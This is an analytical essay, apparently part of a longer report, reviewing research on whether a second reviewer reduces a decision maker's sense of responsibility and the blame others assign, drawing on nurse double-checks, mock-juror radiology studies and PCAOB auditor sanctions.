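Gambling experiments come closer to a shared decision, and some measure felt responsibility directly. In *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* (El Zein, Dolan and Bahrami, 2022), 40 people chose repeatedly between two gambles. In different rounds, they chose alone, chose with a partner and had the computer use only one of the two choices, voted in a group of five, or had another player choose for them. They rated their responsibility before seeing the result in a third of the rounds, and afterwards in another third. They reported feeling less responsible when they played in a team. Brain recordings also showed weaker preparation for movement before the choice and a weaker response to the result.

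In this game, though, the players did have less control, so it was reasonable for them to feel less responsible. With a partner, a player's choice counted in half the rounds. In a group of five whose other members vote at random, one vote decides the result in 6 cases out of 16. The experiment therefore fits the safety lead's situation only if her objection alone cannot stop the release.

The players were also choosing between gambles that, unknown to them, had the same chance of winning, so nobody could have done better by trying harder. *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual* (El Zein and Bahrami, 2020) used gambles with visible odds in two earlier experiments, with 125 and 496 participants. Before each round, people decided whether to choose alone or add their vote to those of four others. Those who had just done badly alone were more likely to join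 the group for the next round. Once in the group, they paid less attention to the expected value of each gamble and to the regret they might feel. They were therefore taking less care, not only describing themselves differently. However, about half the participants played nearly every round in the same way, either alone or in the group, regardless of their earlier results.

Professionals sometimes share decisions so that no one person bears all the responsibility. In interviews for *Physicians' Acceptance of Triage Guidelines in the Context of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, physicians described how two hospitals decided who should enter intensive care. A doctor who did not want to admit a patient had to consult a senior physician at the other hospital. One physician said they had tried to "untie the individual physician from the decision making", and another called it a matter of collective responsibility.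 They also wanted the decisions to be fair. The second doctor had similar training and worked elsewhere, much like a reviewer from another company. But the doctors knew what was at stake for each patient and wanted to share the burden of deciding. Their accounts don't show that anyone examined patients less carefully as a result.

Someone else's involvement does not always reduce self-blame. Sunita Sah reported in 2025 that people who took bad advice blamed themselves more than people who had decided alone. This may be because they could have ignored the advice. Unlike an adviser, a reviewer usually comes in after the decision maker has formed a view. Still, the safety lead could feel less responsible before the release, when she expects the reviewer to catch any mistakes, and blame herself severely afterwards for relying on him.

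### Auditors who expect a review

The discussion so far has treated the second person as someone who shares the work, but the decision maker also has to justify her work to a reviewer, which can make her feel more responsible. A 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock examined when having to justify a judgement reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. Tetlock's conditions for an improvement favour a scheduled review over an inquiry after a failure in one respect, because the decision maker knows about the review in advance. But she can probably guess the views of a reviewer from her own specialism, which makes an improvement less likely.

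Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander (2019), in *Who's Watching?*, gave 47 senior auditors and partners from one of the four largest audit firms information about a company and asked whether it could be expected to stay in business. One group worked under a joint audit, in which two firms audit the same company together. A second expected an internal review by their own firm, and a third expected no review. The European Commission had suggested that joint audits would make auditors more accountable and therefore more sceptical.

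The joint audit group was the least sceptical. On a scale where higher scores meant less doubt about the company's survival, the averages were 3.14 for the joint audit, 2.11 for no review and 1.23 for the internal review. The difference between the joint audit and the internal review was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The three groups did not differ in how they went about the judgement.

The auditors also felt about equally accountable in every group. Hoos and colleagues asked them three questions about this, and the average answers were all high, between 4.94 and 5.29. If working alongside another firm made auditors less sceptical, it did so without any visible drop in how accountable they felt. Their sense of accountability may have come mostly from their own firm, regulators and investors, who were present in every condition. Or it may have changed without their noticing, as may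 have happened with Darley and Latané's students, so their answers would not show it. With only about 16 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a small difference.

The auditors who expected a review by their own firm were the most sceptical. This is slight, unexpected evidence that a reviewer with similar expertise makes auditors more careful, since two auditors from the same firm probably share more methods and training materials than two from different firms. But the two kinds of review differ in other ways. An internal reviewer can affect an auditor's career, whereas a joint auditor shares the decision, so the auditor might worry less about it. The participants may also have disliked the idea of joint audits, which the largest firms had mostly opposed when the Commission proposed them. And 14 of the 47 answered questions about the experimental set-up wrongly, although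 leaving them out did not change the pattern. The result is a reason to doubt that a second firm automatically makes auditors more careful, but it is weak evidence about how similar the two auditors should be.

### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals offer a much larger record of equally trained people checking each other. Many require a second nurse to verify a drug before the first gives it. In an *independent* check, the second nurse works out the dose or confirms the details without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a *primed* check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by reading out the dose and asking if it is right.

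In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital and recorded how they checked each dose. The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. For these, nurses carried out 3,296 primed checks and only 36 independent ones, and the check was incomplete or missing for the other 231. A second person therefore took part almost every time the hospital required it, but rarely had a chance to reach a separate answer.

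Double-checks required by the hospital had no significant association with errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. Where checks were optional, nurses double-checked 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses, a statistically significant difference. A nurse who asks for help with a particular dose may get a more serious check than one who is following a rule. Nurses who volunteer for extra checks may also be more careful in general, which an observational study cannot rule out.

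The observers did not ask the nurses how responsible they felt, so at least two explanations fit the poor results of the required checks. Each nurse may have taken less care because the other was also checking, as the theory of diffusion predicts. Or both may have tried as hard as ever, but the first nurse's answer swayed the second. Telling nurses that they are personally accountable might help with the first problem, but it would do little for the second problem, for which a hospital would need to hide the first nurse's answer from the other nurse.

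*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* found 29 errors in ordering or preparing drugs that the nurses could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the patient. In 14 cases, the two nurses discussed the step that was wrong and did not notice the mistake. In the other 15, the check did not cover that step. Leaving a step out of the check could reflect haste or misplaced trust, but the 14 cases look more like a shared blind spot or one nurse influencing the other. Resuscitation is unusually rushed, so a release review with weeks to spare should catch a larger share of errors.

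Other hospital data are more favourable to double-checking. *Associations of person-related, environment-related and communication-related factors on medication errors*, an audit of past errors, found that errors were less likely to be harmful if staff had double-checked the drug. In *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, 11 of the 260 double-checked prescriptions (4%) had missed doses, which the researchers count as a 30% reduction in risk. The same paper cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking, partly because most studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another review, warns that a recorded check may not have involved independent thought, and lists the belief that a check is unnecessary as one reason nurses skip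 it.

The second checker is nearly always another nurse, so it is difficult to tell whether sharing the same expertise matters. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, a second nurse checked the preparation of some or all drugs in 64 units, and a pharmacist did so in one. Pharmacists have different training from nurses, but one unit is too few for a comparison. None of these studies of witnesses, gamblers, auditors and nurses varied how closely a reviewer's expertise matched the decision maker's while measuring felt responsibility or effort. A hospital could do so by randomly assigning the second check to a nurse or a pharmacist, telling the first nurse in advance which it would be, and recording how carefully she prepared the dose.

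## Do outsiders blame a decision maker less when a second expert missed the same thing?

Outsiders' judgements are easier to study than a person's own sense of responsibility, because researchers can describe the same failure to many people and change only what the second expert did. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues did this in a 2025 experiment with 1,334 American adults acting as mock jurors. Each read about a radiologist (a doctor who interprets scans) who was sued for missing an abnormality. The abnormality was a brain bleed for 652 participants and a cancer for the other 682.

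*If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes five versions of each case shown to mock jurors. In one version, there was no AI. In the others, an AI system either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some jurors also learned how often the AI was wrong. The jurors then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and a "no" counted as siding with the patient.

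| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

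### A small excuse and a large penalty

When participants weren't given the AI's error rates, an AI that also missed the abnormality gave the radiologist little protection. The share of participants who sided with the patient was 6.3 percentage points lower than with no AI in the brain bleed case, and 1.7 points lower in the cancer case. An AI that found the abnormality had a much larger effect, raising that share by 16.6 points in the brain bleed case and 13.5 points in the cancer case.

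Mock jurors sided against the radiologist 22.9 percentage points less often when the AI also missed the bleed than when it found it. Most of that gap is extra blame for the radiologist when the AI contradicted them, so comparing only these two cases would overstate how much a shared miss reduces blame.

The AI's miss may have helped the radiologist modestly, so AuntMinnie's report goes a little too far in concluding that it neither helped nor harmed. If the five groups were about equal in size, the difference of 6.3 points has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the AI's miss could have lowered the share by as much as 18 points or raised it by 6. Pooling the two cases gives a reduction of about 4 points, with a margin of about 8.

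The reputational argument predicts the direction of these changes better than their size. In the worked example, the probability that the safety lead is able was 0.29 when errors were independent, 0.46 when a similar reviewer also missed the flaw and 0.13 when the reviewer caught it. The gain and loss were about equal and cancelled out on average, but the changes in mock jurors' verdicts need not. On these figures, if the AI finds more than about 28% of the bleeds that a radiologist misses, the radiologist will do worse with mock jurors on average across all those misses than with no AI. For cancers, the threshold is about 11%. Both thresholds are rough because they depend on how much a joint miss protects the radiologist, and that effect is small and uncertain.

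The experiment also differs from the model, where the reviewer's catch only reveals that the safety lead missed something. The radiologist in the experiment had the AI's help and still reported nothing abnormal, so some of the extra blame may be for dismissing a warning. If a release needs the reviewer's sign-off, the safety lead will have to answer only for risks they both missed, and in the experiment, a shared miss did little to reduce blame.

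### How reliable the second reader seems

Telling mock jurors the AI's error rates changed the results. When they learned that only 1% of the scans the AI clears are abnormal, 34% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case, 22 percentage points fewer than with no AI. In the cancer case, the drop was about 9 points, which could be chance. A second expert's miss may therefore protect a decision maker mainly when observers believe that expert rarely misses anything.

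An experiment by Lowe and colleagues found something similar for auditors who used a decision aid, a tool that recommends a judgement. Jurors held an auditor less responsible for an audit failure if the auditor had relied on a highly reliable aid, even though the aid was wrong. They held an auditor who overrode such an aid more responsible than one who had not used one. Using an unreliable aid made almost no difference.

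The 1% figure is a *false omission rate*, the share of cleared scans that are in fact abnormal, and it is low whenever abnormalities are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI misses 10 of them and raises no false alarms. It clears 990 scans, 10 of them abnormal, so its false omission rate is about 1% even though it misses half of the bleeds. The mock jurors may have excused the radiologist because they took the figure for a miss rate. An AI developer could make the same mistake about a reviewer. If very few models have a serious flaw, nearly every model the reviewer approves will be safe, however carelessly he reads the test results.

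The researchers offer a different explanation: hearing about one party's errors makes people more forgiving of errors in general. Bernstein said in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people often assume AI is "magic and gets everything perfect". But if the mock jurors had assumed that, they should have taken the AI's miss as strong evidence that the bleed was nearly invisible, and excused the radiologist without being told the AI's error rate. Bernstein's explanation works better for the versions in which the AI found the abnormality, because dismissing an AI's alarm is more reasonable if half of its alarms are false.

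The experiment also doesn't show whether a human colleague would protect the radiologist more than an AI does. There is good reason to think so, because the legal standard is the care that radiologists ordinarily use. Another radiologist's miss is direct evidence of what radiologists ordinarily miss, while an AI's is at best indirect. By the same reasoning, a second tester's miss should help the safety lead more than an aviation expert's would, if observers judge her by what testers normally do.

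### One person reading twice

In March 2026, Bernstein, Baird and colleagues published a follow-up in which 282 participants judged a radiologist who missed the same brain bleed. The AI flagged the scan in both versions. In one, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it, and saw no bleed. In the other, the radiologist read it before and after getting the AI's result, and saw no bleed either time. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 106 of 142 people (74.7%) faulted the radiologist who read once, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) faulted the one who read twice.

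The second figure is close to the 56.3% for a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment, so the extra reading removed roughly all the extra blame for contradicting the AI. But the same radiologist read the scan both times and made the same mistake, so no second expert was involved. The result shows how much outsiders value visible diligence, even when it adds no independent knowledge.

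It isn't clear why the second reading helped so much. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may reward a deliberate process, and that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. The first idea is plausible, but the second is odd because the radiologist who read once overruled the machine. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the study did not explore people's reasons. The study also didn't test a case in which the AI missed the bleed too, which would be the closest match to a risk that both the safety lead and her reviewer missed.

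If the safety lead can show that a second person spent a week on the test results, observers may blame her less because the process looks careful. They could react this way whether the second person was a tester or a lawyer, which would make it harder to tell whether the reviewer's expertise affects blame.

Baird thinks the prospect of these verdicts pushes radiologists to agree with AI, which leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you," he told Penn State. The same pressure could turn a reviewer's advice into something close to a veto. A safety lead who is free to overrule the reviewer may not dare to, because she would face more blame if he proved right than if she had never asked him.

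### Is blame divided or multiplied?

The total blame for a missed risk need not be fixed, although people often talk about sharing blame as if it were. Suppose observers would rate the safety lead's blame at 80 out of 100 if she had decided alone. If a reviewer missed the danger too, they might rate each of them at 40, which leaves the total unchanged. They might instead rate each at 60, so that she gets some relief but the total rises, or at 80, so that the total doubles and she gets no relief. The reviewer gets as much blame as she does in all three cases, so asking how much people blame him cannot show whether they blame her less.

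Evidence on advisers suggests that involving a second person can increase the total blame. In *The Power of Advice*, Hanson, Starr and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge humans and robots who gave or received advice about moral choices. In the first experiment, with 555 participants, people blamed advisers about as much as if the advisers had made the decision themselves. The second experiment, with 1,326 participants, replicated this result and added deciders who followed or ignored the advice. People penalised deciders for ignoring it, especially when a robot ignored a human.

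If the reviewer counts as an adviser, observers could blame him nearly as much as if he had released the model himself. We still wouldn't know whether they blamed the safety lead less because he had agreed with her. The advisers also knew what they were recommending, whereas the reviewer said nothing about email because he never thought of it. Observers might see his approval as a recommendation to release, or they might see only an oversight and blame him less.

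Other evidence suggests that outsiders do divide blame to some extent. In the experiments on people who caused a death together, participants punished each person less than someone who had caused a death alone. But those people had all taken part in the harmful act, and a reviewer who fails to stop a release may seem to have played a smaller part.

An AI may also be hard to blame. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) found in *Intelligence brings responsibility* that people saw even a basic AI assistant as sharing responsibility with its human user. But people also saw the assistants very much as tools, and gave the more active ones more credit than blame. If a colleague can take on blame that an AI cannot, the radiology experiments may underestimate how much a human reviewer would reduce the blame on the decision maker.

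Decision makers behave as if they can pass on some of the blame. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers to plan how many walking aids a company should produce. A marketing expert or an AI recommended a sales forecast that the researchers had deliberately made poor. If a manager's final forecast was off by more than 10%, the board would question their competence and they would have to justify the error in writing. Some managers could avoid having to justify any error by leaving the recommended forecast unchanged. The researchers call the adviser in this version "blamable".

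Managers with a human adviser changed the bad forecast by an average of 5.05% when they could not blame the adviser and 2.76% when they could. Their final forecasts were off by 17.0% when they could not blame the adviser and 18.4% when they could, though the evidence for this difference is weak. Being able to blame an AI adviser did not reduce the corrections. Managers reported feeling less responsible when they could blame the adviser, whether human or AI.

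The managers may just not have wanted to write the justification, especially since the whole task paid less than two euros. Aschauer and colleagues reply that laziness should have had the same effect with an AI adviser. That is a fair point, but the groups were small and uneven. Comprehension checks cut the sample from 225 to 143, leaving 23 managers with a human adviser they could blame and 43 with one they couldn't. No one observed a boss letting a manager off, because the relief was built into the rules of the game. The experiment shows what people do when they expect an adviser to protect them. A safety lead with the same expectation might not follow up on a doubtful test result because her reviewer had accepted it, even if the public would later blame her in full.

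### Auditors who relied on someone else

Mock-jury studies of auditors are closer to the case of a human reviewer. *When does utilizing valuation specialists reduce auditors' litigation risk?* (Brown, Grenier and colleagues, 2019) describes two experiments about an alleged audit failure. In the first, jurors were less likely to find auditors negligent if the auditors had consulted a valuation specialist, an expert in estimating what assets are worth. Consulting a specialist helped only when the company's own estimate was aggressive, meaning it pushed the limits of what the evidence could support.

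Consulting a valuation specialist lowered the blame on the auditor even though the two have different expertise, so a second person does not need the same expertise to offer protection. No auditor in the experiment consulted a fellow auditor instead, so it cannot show which of the two would protect better.

In the second experiment, jurors were less likely to judge auditors negligent when the auditors had consulted an external specialist rather than one from their own firm. The jurors thought the external specialist was more independent of the client. They were also less likely to find negligence when auditors who had started with an internal specialist brought in an external one to review the work. Both kinds of specialist worked in the same field but differed in their ties to the audit firm, so this is evidence about having independent interests rather than independent knowledge.

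A second expert who lacks independence may even increase the blame on the decision maker. Alderman and Kennedy Jollineau (2015), in *Are Judgments About Auditor Liability Influenced by Audit Committee Expertise and Independence?*, varied the expertise and independence of an audit committee, the group of company directors who oversee the audit. Potential jurors judged the auditors less liable when the committee was independent of management, and most liable when it had a lot of financial expertise but little independence. The researchers attribute this to an expectation that powerful committee members will use their influence for their own ends.

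This experiment varied how expert the overseers were, not how closely their expertise matched the auditors', although a committee with more financial expertise does have more in common with auditors. If jurors saw the committee that way, a reviewer who shares the safety lead's specialism and also wants the release to succeed could increase her blame, because observers may suspect that he understood the danger and let it pass.

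The second person's work can also replace some of the first person's. *How Following Regulatory Guidance Can Increase Auditors' Litigation Risk Exposure* examines audits of companies with many locations, where the US audit regulator tells outside auditors to rely on a client's internal auditors if they are competent and objective. Internal and outside auditors do similar work, so of these studies, this one is probably the closest to the case of a colleague with similar expertise. Following the regulator's advice did not lower jurors' assessments of negligence and could even raise them. A plausible reason is that relying on someone else's checks looks like doing less. A safety lead who skips a test because the reviewer will run it might get the same reaction, but one who runs the test and then asks the reviewer to repeat it should look more careful.

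*Evidence on how different interventions affect juror assessment of auditor legal culpability* (Brown, Majors and Peecher, 2020) may help make sense of these mixed results. In its experiments, two beliefs helped explain how much jurors blamed an audit firm for missing a fraud: that the fraud had been easy to detect, and that the firm had quietly gone along with what management was doing. A second expert could affect both beliefs. If he also missed the danger, that suggests it was hard to detect, which should help the decision maker. But if he is her friend or depends on the same client, his approval can look as if they both went along with something.

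Brown, Majors and Peecher also found that a lower chance of blame can come with a heavier penalty. They tested a rule that stops jurors from second-guessing judgements made in good faith, and a short training in negligence law. Both made jurors less harsh on average, but the few who still found against the firm set higher damages than jurors who did so without the rule or the training. If a second expert's miss had the same effect, a verdict against the safety lead would be less likely but would carry higher damages.

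### Peers, employers and real juries

The written cases (vignettes) in these experiments differ in one or two details, and each participant is randomly assigned one to read. When mock jurors blame one radiologist more than another, the detail the researchers changed is almost certainly the cause. It is much less certain that the same detail would matter as much in a courtroom. Most malpractice cases settle out of court, according to Penn State's article. Participants in the radiology experiments gave a yes-or-no answer after reading a short description, while a real jury hears witnesses and deliberates. So 50% of mock jurors siding with a patient does not mean that patients would win half of such trials. A yes-or-no answer can also hide a change in blame too small to change anyone's mind about the duty of care.

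Mark Peecher, an accounting professor, told Gies College of Business (2024) that lawyers who sue auditors prefer jurors not to think too hard about technical evidence, because the simple claim that the auditor should have caught the problem appeals to jurors' misconceptions about audits. The defence has to get jurors to think harder. It could argue that a second expert's miss shows how hard the danger was to find, but that takes some thought, and jurors could easily find it less persuasive than the simpler claim that both experts should have found the danger.

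Hindsight adds to the problem. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once someone points out an abnormality on a scan, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A written description may not have this effect. *The influence of outcome knowledge on judges* (Jordan Lowe and Reckers, 2006) reviewed studies in which knowing about a bad outcome robustly affected how judges and jurors evaluated auditors. The email attack would look obvious to a jury that had just watched a demonstration of it, and the jury might then think two people had missed something obvious.

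Professional peers know how hard the work is and may be more forgiving. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compared 248 German physicians with 1,202 American and 1,358 German lay people. Everyone read about a cancer patient who was harmed after a doctor consulted an AI about the chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. On average, the physicians' ratings were 0.67 points higher than the American lay people's.

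American lay people rated a doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose the doctor gave, whether that dose was standard or nonstandard. For the standard dose, the rating was 5.45 if the AI had agreed and 5.03 if it had recommended something else. For the nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. The physicians also rated doctors higher when the AI had agreed, but the difference was statistically significant only for the nonstandard dose. For German lay people, it was significant only for the standard dose.

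All the doctors in this experiment consulted an AI, so the results don't show how much agreeing with it reduced blame and how much contradicting it added blame. The first radiology experiment suggests that most of the difference could be added blame. The physicians were also judging a stranger they had only read about, while the safety lead's colleagues may be her friends or her rivals for promotion, and may have used the same collection of prompts themselves.

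None of these experiments asked employers to judge anyone. The managers in the forecasting game had to guess what an imaginary board would think. Unlike a mock juror, a real employer can look up what the safety lead and the reviewer missed on earlier releases, and whether they tend to miss the same things. It also has to decide whether to let the safety lead approve the next model, and her past record may matter more to that decision than how blameworthy she was this time.

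## Who is penalised when both the decision maker and the reviewer fail?

Regulators, unlike mock jurors, impose real penalties, and auditing has a public record of them. An audit firm checks a company's accounts and issues a report on them. The *engagement partner* leads the audit and is the decision maker. In the United States, the engagement quality reviewer who approves the report must be competent in the same field as the partner. Auditing is therefore a good place to check whether shared expertise lowers the formal penalty for a missed risk.

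### What the reviewer must do

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its *AS 1220* sets the rules for reviewers.

The reviewer must know enough about accounting, auditing and financial reporting to lead the same audit himself. A reviewer from within the audit firm must be a partner or hold an equivalent post, but the firm can also bring in an outsider. He must be independent of the company under audit. He cannot have been the engagement partner on either of the two previous audits, though some firms are exempt from this restriction. According to the PCAOB's *Inspection Observations Related to Engagement Quality Reviews* (2023), the restriction helps reviewers withstand pressure from the partner. It also prevents a former engagement partner from reviewing his own judgements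 when his successor has kept them.

The review covers the audit's *significant judgments*, the decisions its conclusion depends on. The reviewer talks to the partner and the team and reads their documents. He evaluates how they planned the audit, how large an error they decided would matter, which risks they treated as significant, and what they did about them. He also looks at how they handled the errors they found and whether they consulted others on contentious points. If he identifies a significant risk the team didn't list, he has to evaluate their response to that too.

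The reviewer's last step is to give *concurring approval*. He may give it only if he has carried out the review with due professional care and is not aware of a significant deficiency, such as too little evidence or a wrong conclusion. The firm cannot let the client use the report until he gives it. He must also leave a record that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could follow.

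These rules create a lot of overlap in expertise. Both people are qualified to lead the same audit, and the reviewer works largely from the team's own files. But the competence rule only sets a minimum, so a firm could meet it with a reviewer from another firm or one who has spent their career in other industries.

The condition for approval depends on what the reviewer is aware of, so a reviewer with the same blind spot as the partner could honestly approve a bad audit. Whether he had broken the standard would depend on how carefully he had worked. The partner and reviewer might both escape a penalty if they made the same understandable mistake, but both could be penalised if they were careless in the same way.

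### What happens to the partner's responsibility

A review does not formally reduce the partner's responsibility, because under *AS 1220* the partner "remains responsible for the engagement and its performance". The reviewer should not make decisions for the team or take over any of its responsibilities. In a December 2022 case, a reviewer had carried out some of the audit procedures himself and prepared working papers on two audits. The PCAOB found that he had failed to stay objective.

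The reviewer's duty is therefore in addition to the partner's and does not reduce it. Similarly, adding a reviewer with a veto did not change the safety lead's score on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

That still leaves the size of the penalty open. A regulator could hold the partner fully responsible but still impose a shorter ban or a smaller fine if it thought a competent reviewer's agreement made the mistake more understandable. The standard neither requires nor forbids this reduction, so the answer depends on what regulators have done.

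### Sanctions against reviewers

*An Analysis of SEC and PCAOB Enforcement Actions Against Engagement Quality Reviewers* (Kozloski, Messier and Kochetova-Kozloski, 2010) found 28 cases since 1993 in which the SEC or PCAOB had sanctioned a reviewer. Only eight involved the largest firms. In 23 cases, the violations included a lack of due professional care. The reviewer had shown too little scepticism in 22 cases and had relied too much on what the company's managers said in 20. In about half of the 28 cases, the reviewer lost the right to practise before the SEC or PCAOB for three years or more.

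A reviewer who approves someone else's bad audit can therefore lose a large part of his career. It is harder to tell whether shared expertise caused these failures. A reviewer who looked hard but missed a problem because he shared the partner's blind spot would probably have met the standard of due care, so he would not be among the 28. The cases where reviewers relied too much on managers are closer to a shared blind spot, since the partner's team had probably heard the same explanations from the same people. But a reviewer with a completely different background could also believe a manager too easily.

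A count of sanctioned reviewers also cannot show how regulators treat partners. But individual cases show that regulators sometimes punish both. In February 2024, the PCAOB barred and fined both an engagement partner and a reviewer over failures in auditing a company's accounts and internal controls, according to its *All Enforcement Updates*.

A partner and a reviewer can face different charges over the same audit. The *Auditor Liability Bulletin*, published by the law firm King & Spalding, describes a case about two audits from 2018 and 2019. The partner, de los Santos, had used international auditing standards instead of the required PCAOB standards and had not tested controls over many important accounts. He had to answer for the missing work, and the reviewer, Rodríguez, for giving both audits concurring approval.

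The PCAOB alleged that three partners at Somerset CPAs broke its rules while leading or reviewing four audits of three companies, King & Spalding reported. One of them, Douglas Fahrnow, allegedly failed in both roles by doing too little to check one company's revenue and taking too little care when he reviewed the audits of the other two.

The SEC has also acted against reviewers. King & Spalding's *SEC Issues Settled Order Against Audit Partner* (2023) describes the case of Michael Messina, who reviewed four annual audits of one company for the firm Marcum. The SEC alleged that he failed to evaluate the team's judgements and evidence properly, which left substantive problems unaddressed. Without admitting or denying this, he settled, paid $30,000 and accepted a suspension, with the right to apply for reinstatement after two years. Forman and Karageorge's *2025 Enforcement Activity Involving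 Auditors* (2026) puts the SEC's median fine on individuals at about the same amount for 2022 to 2024. This is only one settlement, but the fine was not unusually small despite the reviewer's secondary role.

Partners who skip the review might seem a useful comparison because they decided alone. In July 2026, the PCAOB revoked the registration of a Hong Kong firm that had obtained no quality review for any of six audits. It barred the firm's managing partner and fined him and the firm a combined $60,000, according to *PCAOB issues first enforcement order since January* (Ho, 2026). He can ask to return after two years. The PCAOB barred another partner, Crofoot, for three years, according to King & Spalding. His firm had no adequate procedure to ensure that every audit was reviewed, and he had altered a file after learning that inspectors had selected it.

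Skipping the review is itself a violation, and both cases also involved other misconduct, so these penalties don't show what partners would face if they were allowed to work alone. Because the rules require a reviewer for every such audit, there are no partners lawfully working alone to compare with the rest.

### What inspectors find

The PCAOB also inspects audits and notifies firms of deficiencies through *comment forms*. It analysed the forms from 2021 and 2022 that cited problems with firms' quality reviews. In 82% of them, reviewers had missed deficiencies in the audit that inspectors later found. Only 6% concerned firms that had not made sure their reviewers were competent, independent or objective enough, including some that let a recent engagement partner do the review. Poor documentation and missing approvals were each cited in 6%, and the lack of any review in 5%. One form could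 cover several problems.

The typical criticism is that an apparently qualified reviewer overlooked something. It seems more likely that these reviewers lacked time, independence or a fresh look at the evidence than that the competence rule led them to make the same errors as the decision maker, although correlated errors could produce the same result. The inspectors who found the deficiencies apply the same auditing standards, and many of them trained as auditors, so at least these problems were visible to someone with an auditor's training.

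Some evidence supports the explanation about time. In June 2023, the PCAOB found that one firm lacked adequate policies to keep partners' workloads manageable enough for reviewers to do their job competently. The PCAOB also reminds firms to schedule enough time for the review and for the team to respond to it. In *Engagement Quality Review*, PCAOB staff looked back at the effects of AS 1220. They found that reviewers were spending more hours on their reviews and getting involved earlier, but that the increase in hours was very small relative to the total hours of an audit. They also found some evidence that audits had improved, though they warned that their data could not show that the standard was the cause.

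Inspectors wrote these forms only when they found something wrong with the reviews, so 82% is not the share of reviews that fail. A reviewer who makes the partner fix a problem before the report goes out does not add to the count. The share of inspected firms with at least one such form rose from 37% in 2020 to 42% in 2022. Among the US members of the six largest global networks, it rose by 33 percentage points in a single year, which probably means two more firms. Inspectors also don't choose audits at random, so it is risky to use these figures to estimate how often reviewers in general miss things.

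### Fewer individual penalties

The number of people penalised also depends on the regulator. Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*, a review of 2025, counted 37 actions, 33 of which concerned the performance of audits.

| PCAOB actions about audits | Yearly average, 2020–2024 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 28 | 40 | 33 |
| Individuals sanctioned | 21 | 25 | 12 |
| Firms sanctioned | 20 | 28 | 27 |
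| Total fines on individuals | $713,000 | $1.33 million | $375,000 |
| Total fines on firms | $12.9 million | $34.1 million | $17.2 million |

The number of individuals sanctioned halved in 2025, while the number of firms barely changed. Forman and Karageorge found that the PCAOB and SEC barred or suspended every individual they sanctioned in 2025, compared with 72% in 2024. According to Cornerstone Research, the PCAOB's temporary bars averaged 2.8 years and its median fine on an individual was $29,000. Fines alone understate the penalty, because a bar from auditing public companies can cost a partner more than that in lost income.

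These totals show how quickly the chance of any penalty can change, although they do not separate partners from reviewers. The PCAOB completed 28 actions about audits in 2025 before its chair, Erica Williams, left on 22 July, and only five in the rest of the year. A sudden improvement in auditors' care is very unlikely to explain that fall. Forman and Karageorge expected a further substantial fall in 2026, and the order against the Hong Kong firm was the first that the PCAOB had posted since 13 January. Ceresney, June and Flinn (2026) reported in *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* that the PCAOB had reorganised its enforcement division into five specialised units in November.

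The PCAOB is also shifting its attention from individual audits to firms' systems. On 2 November 2026, the SEC approved changes to QC 1000, the PCAOB's standard on quality control. Vien's *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* reports that the board's new chair, Jim Logothetis, plans inspections that look less at individual files and more at those systems. Inspectors who open fewer files will presumably find fewer cases where a partner and a reviewer missed the same thing. Formal penalties would then fall more on firms, and both people would be less likely to face a personal sanction, whatever their expertise.

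### Failures that nobody pursued

Sanctions data leave out failures that regulators never discovered or chose not to pursue. The PCAOB must also keep its cases confidential until they are final, so investigations that ended without a sanction do not appear in the record. These omissions can badly distort a comparison between partners and reviewers.

Suppose that in each of 100 audits, the partner and the reviewer both miss a fraud. The regulator sanctions 30 of the partners and 10 of their reviewers. Someone who looks only at the 10 sanctioned reviewers will find that all their partners were sanctioned too, and may conclude that the regulator always sanctions both. Starting from the 30 sanctioned partners would show that 20 of their reviewers were not sanctioned. Both approaches miss the other 70 audits, in which the regulator sanctioned neither person.

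If regulators were more lenient towards partners whose reviewers seemed especially competent, they would probably show some of that leniency by not bringing cases, and the public record would omit those partners. To test this, a researcher would need a full list of failed audits and a comparison of each reviewer's background with the partner's. Even then, the competence rule limits how much those backgrounds can differ.

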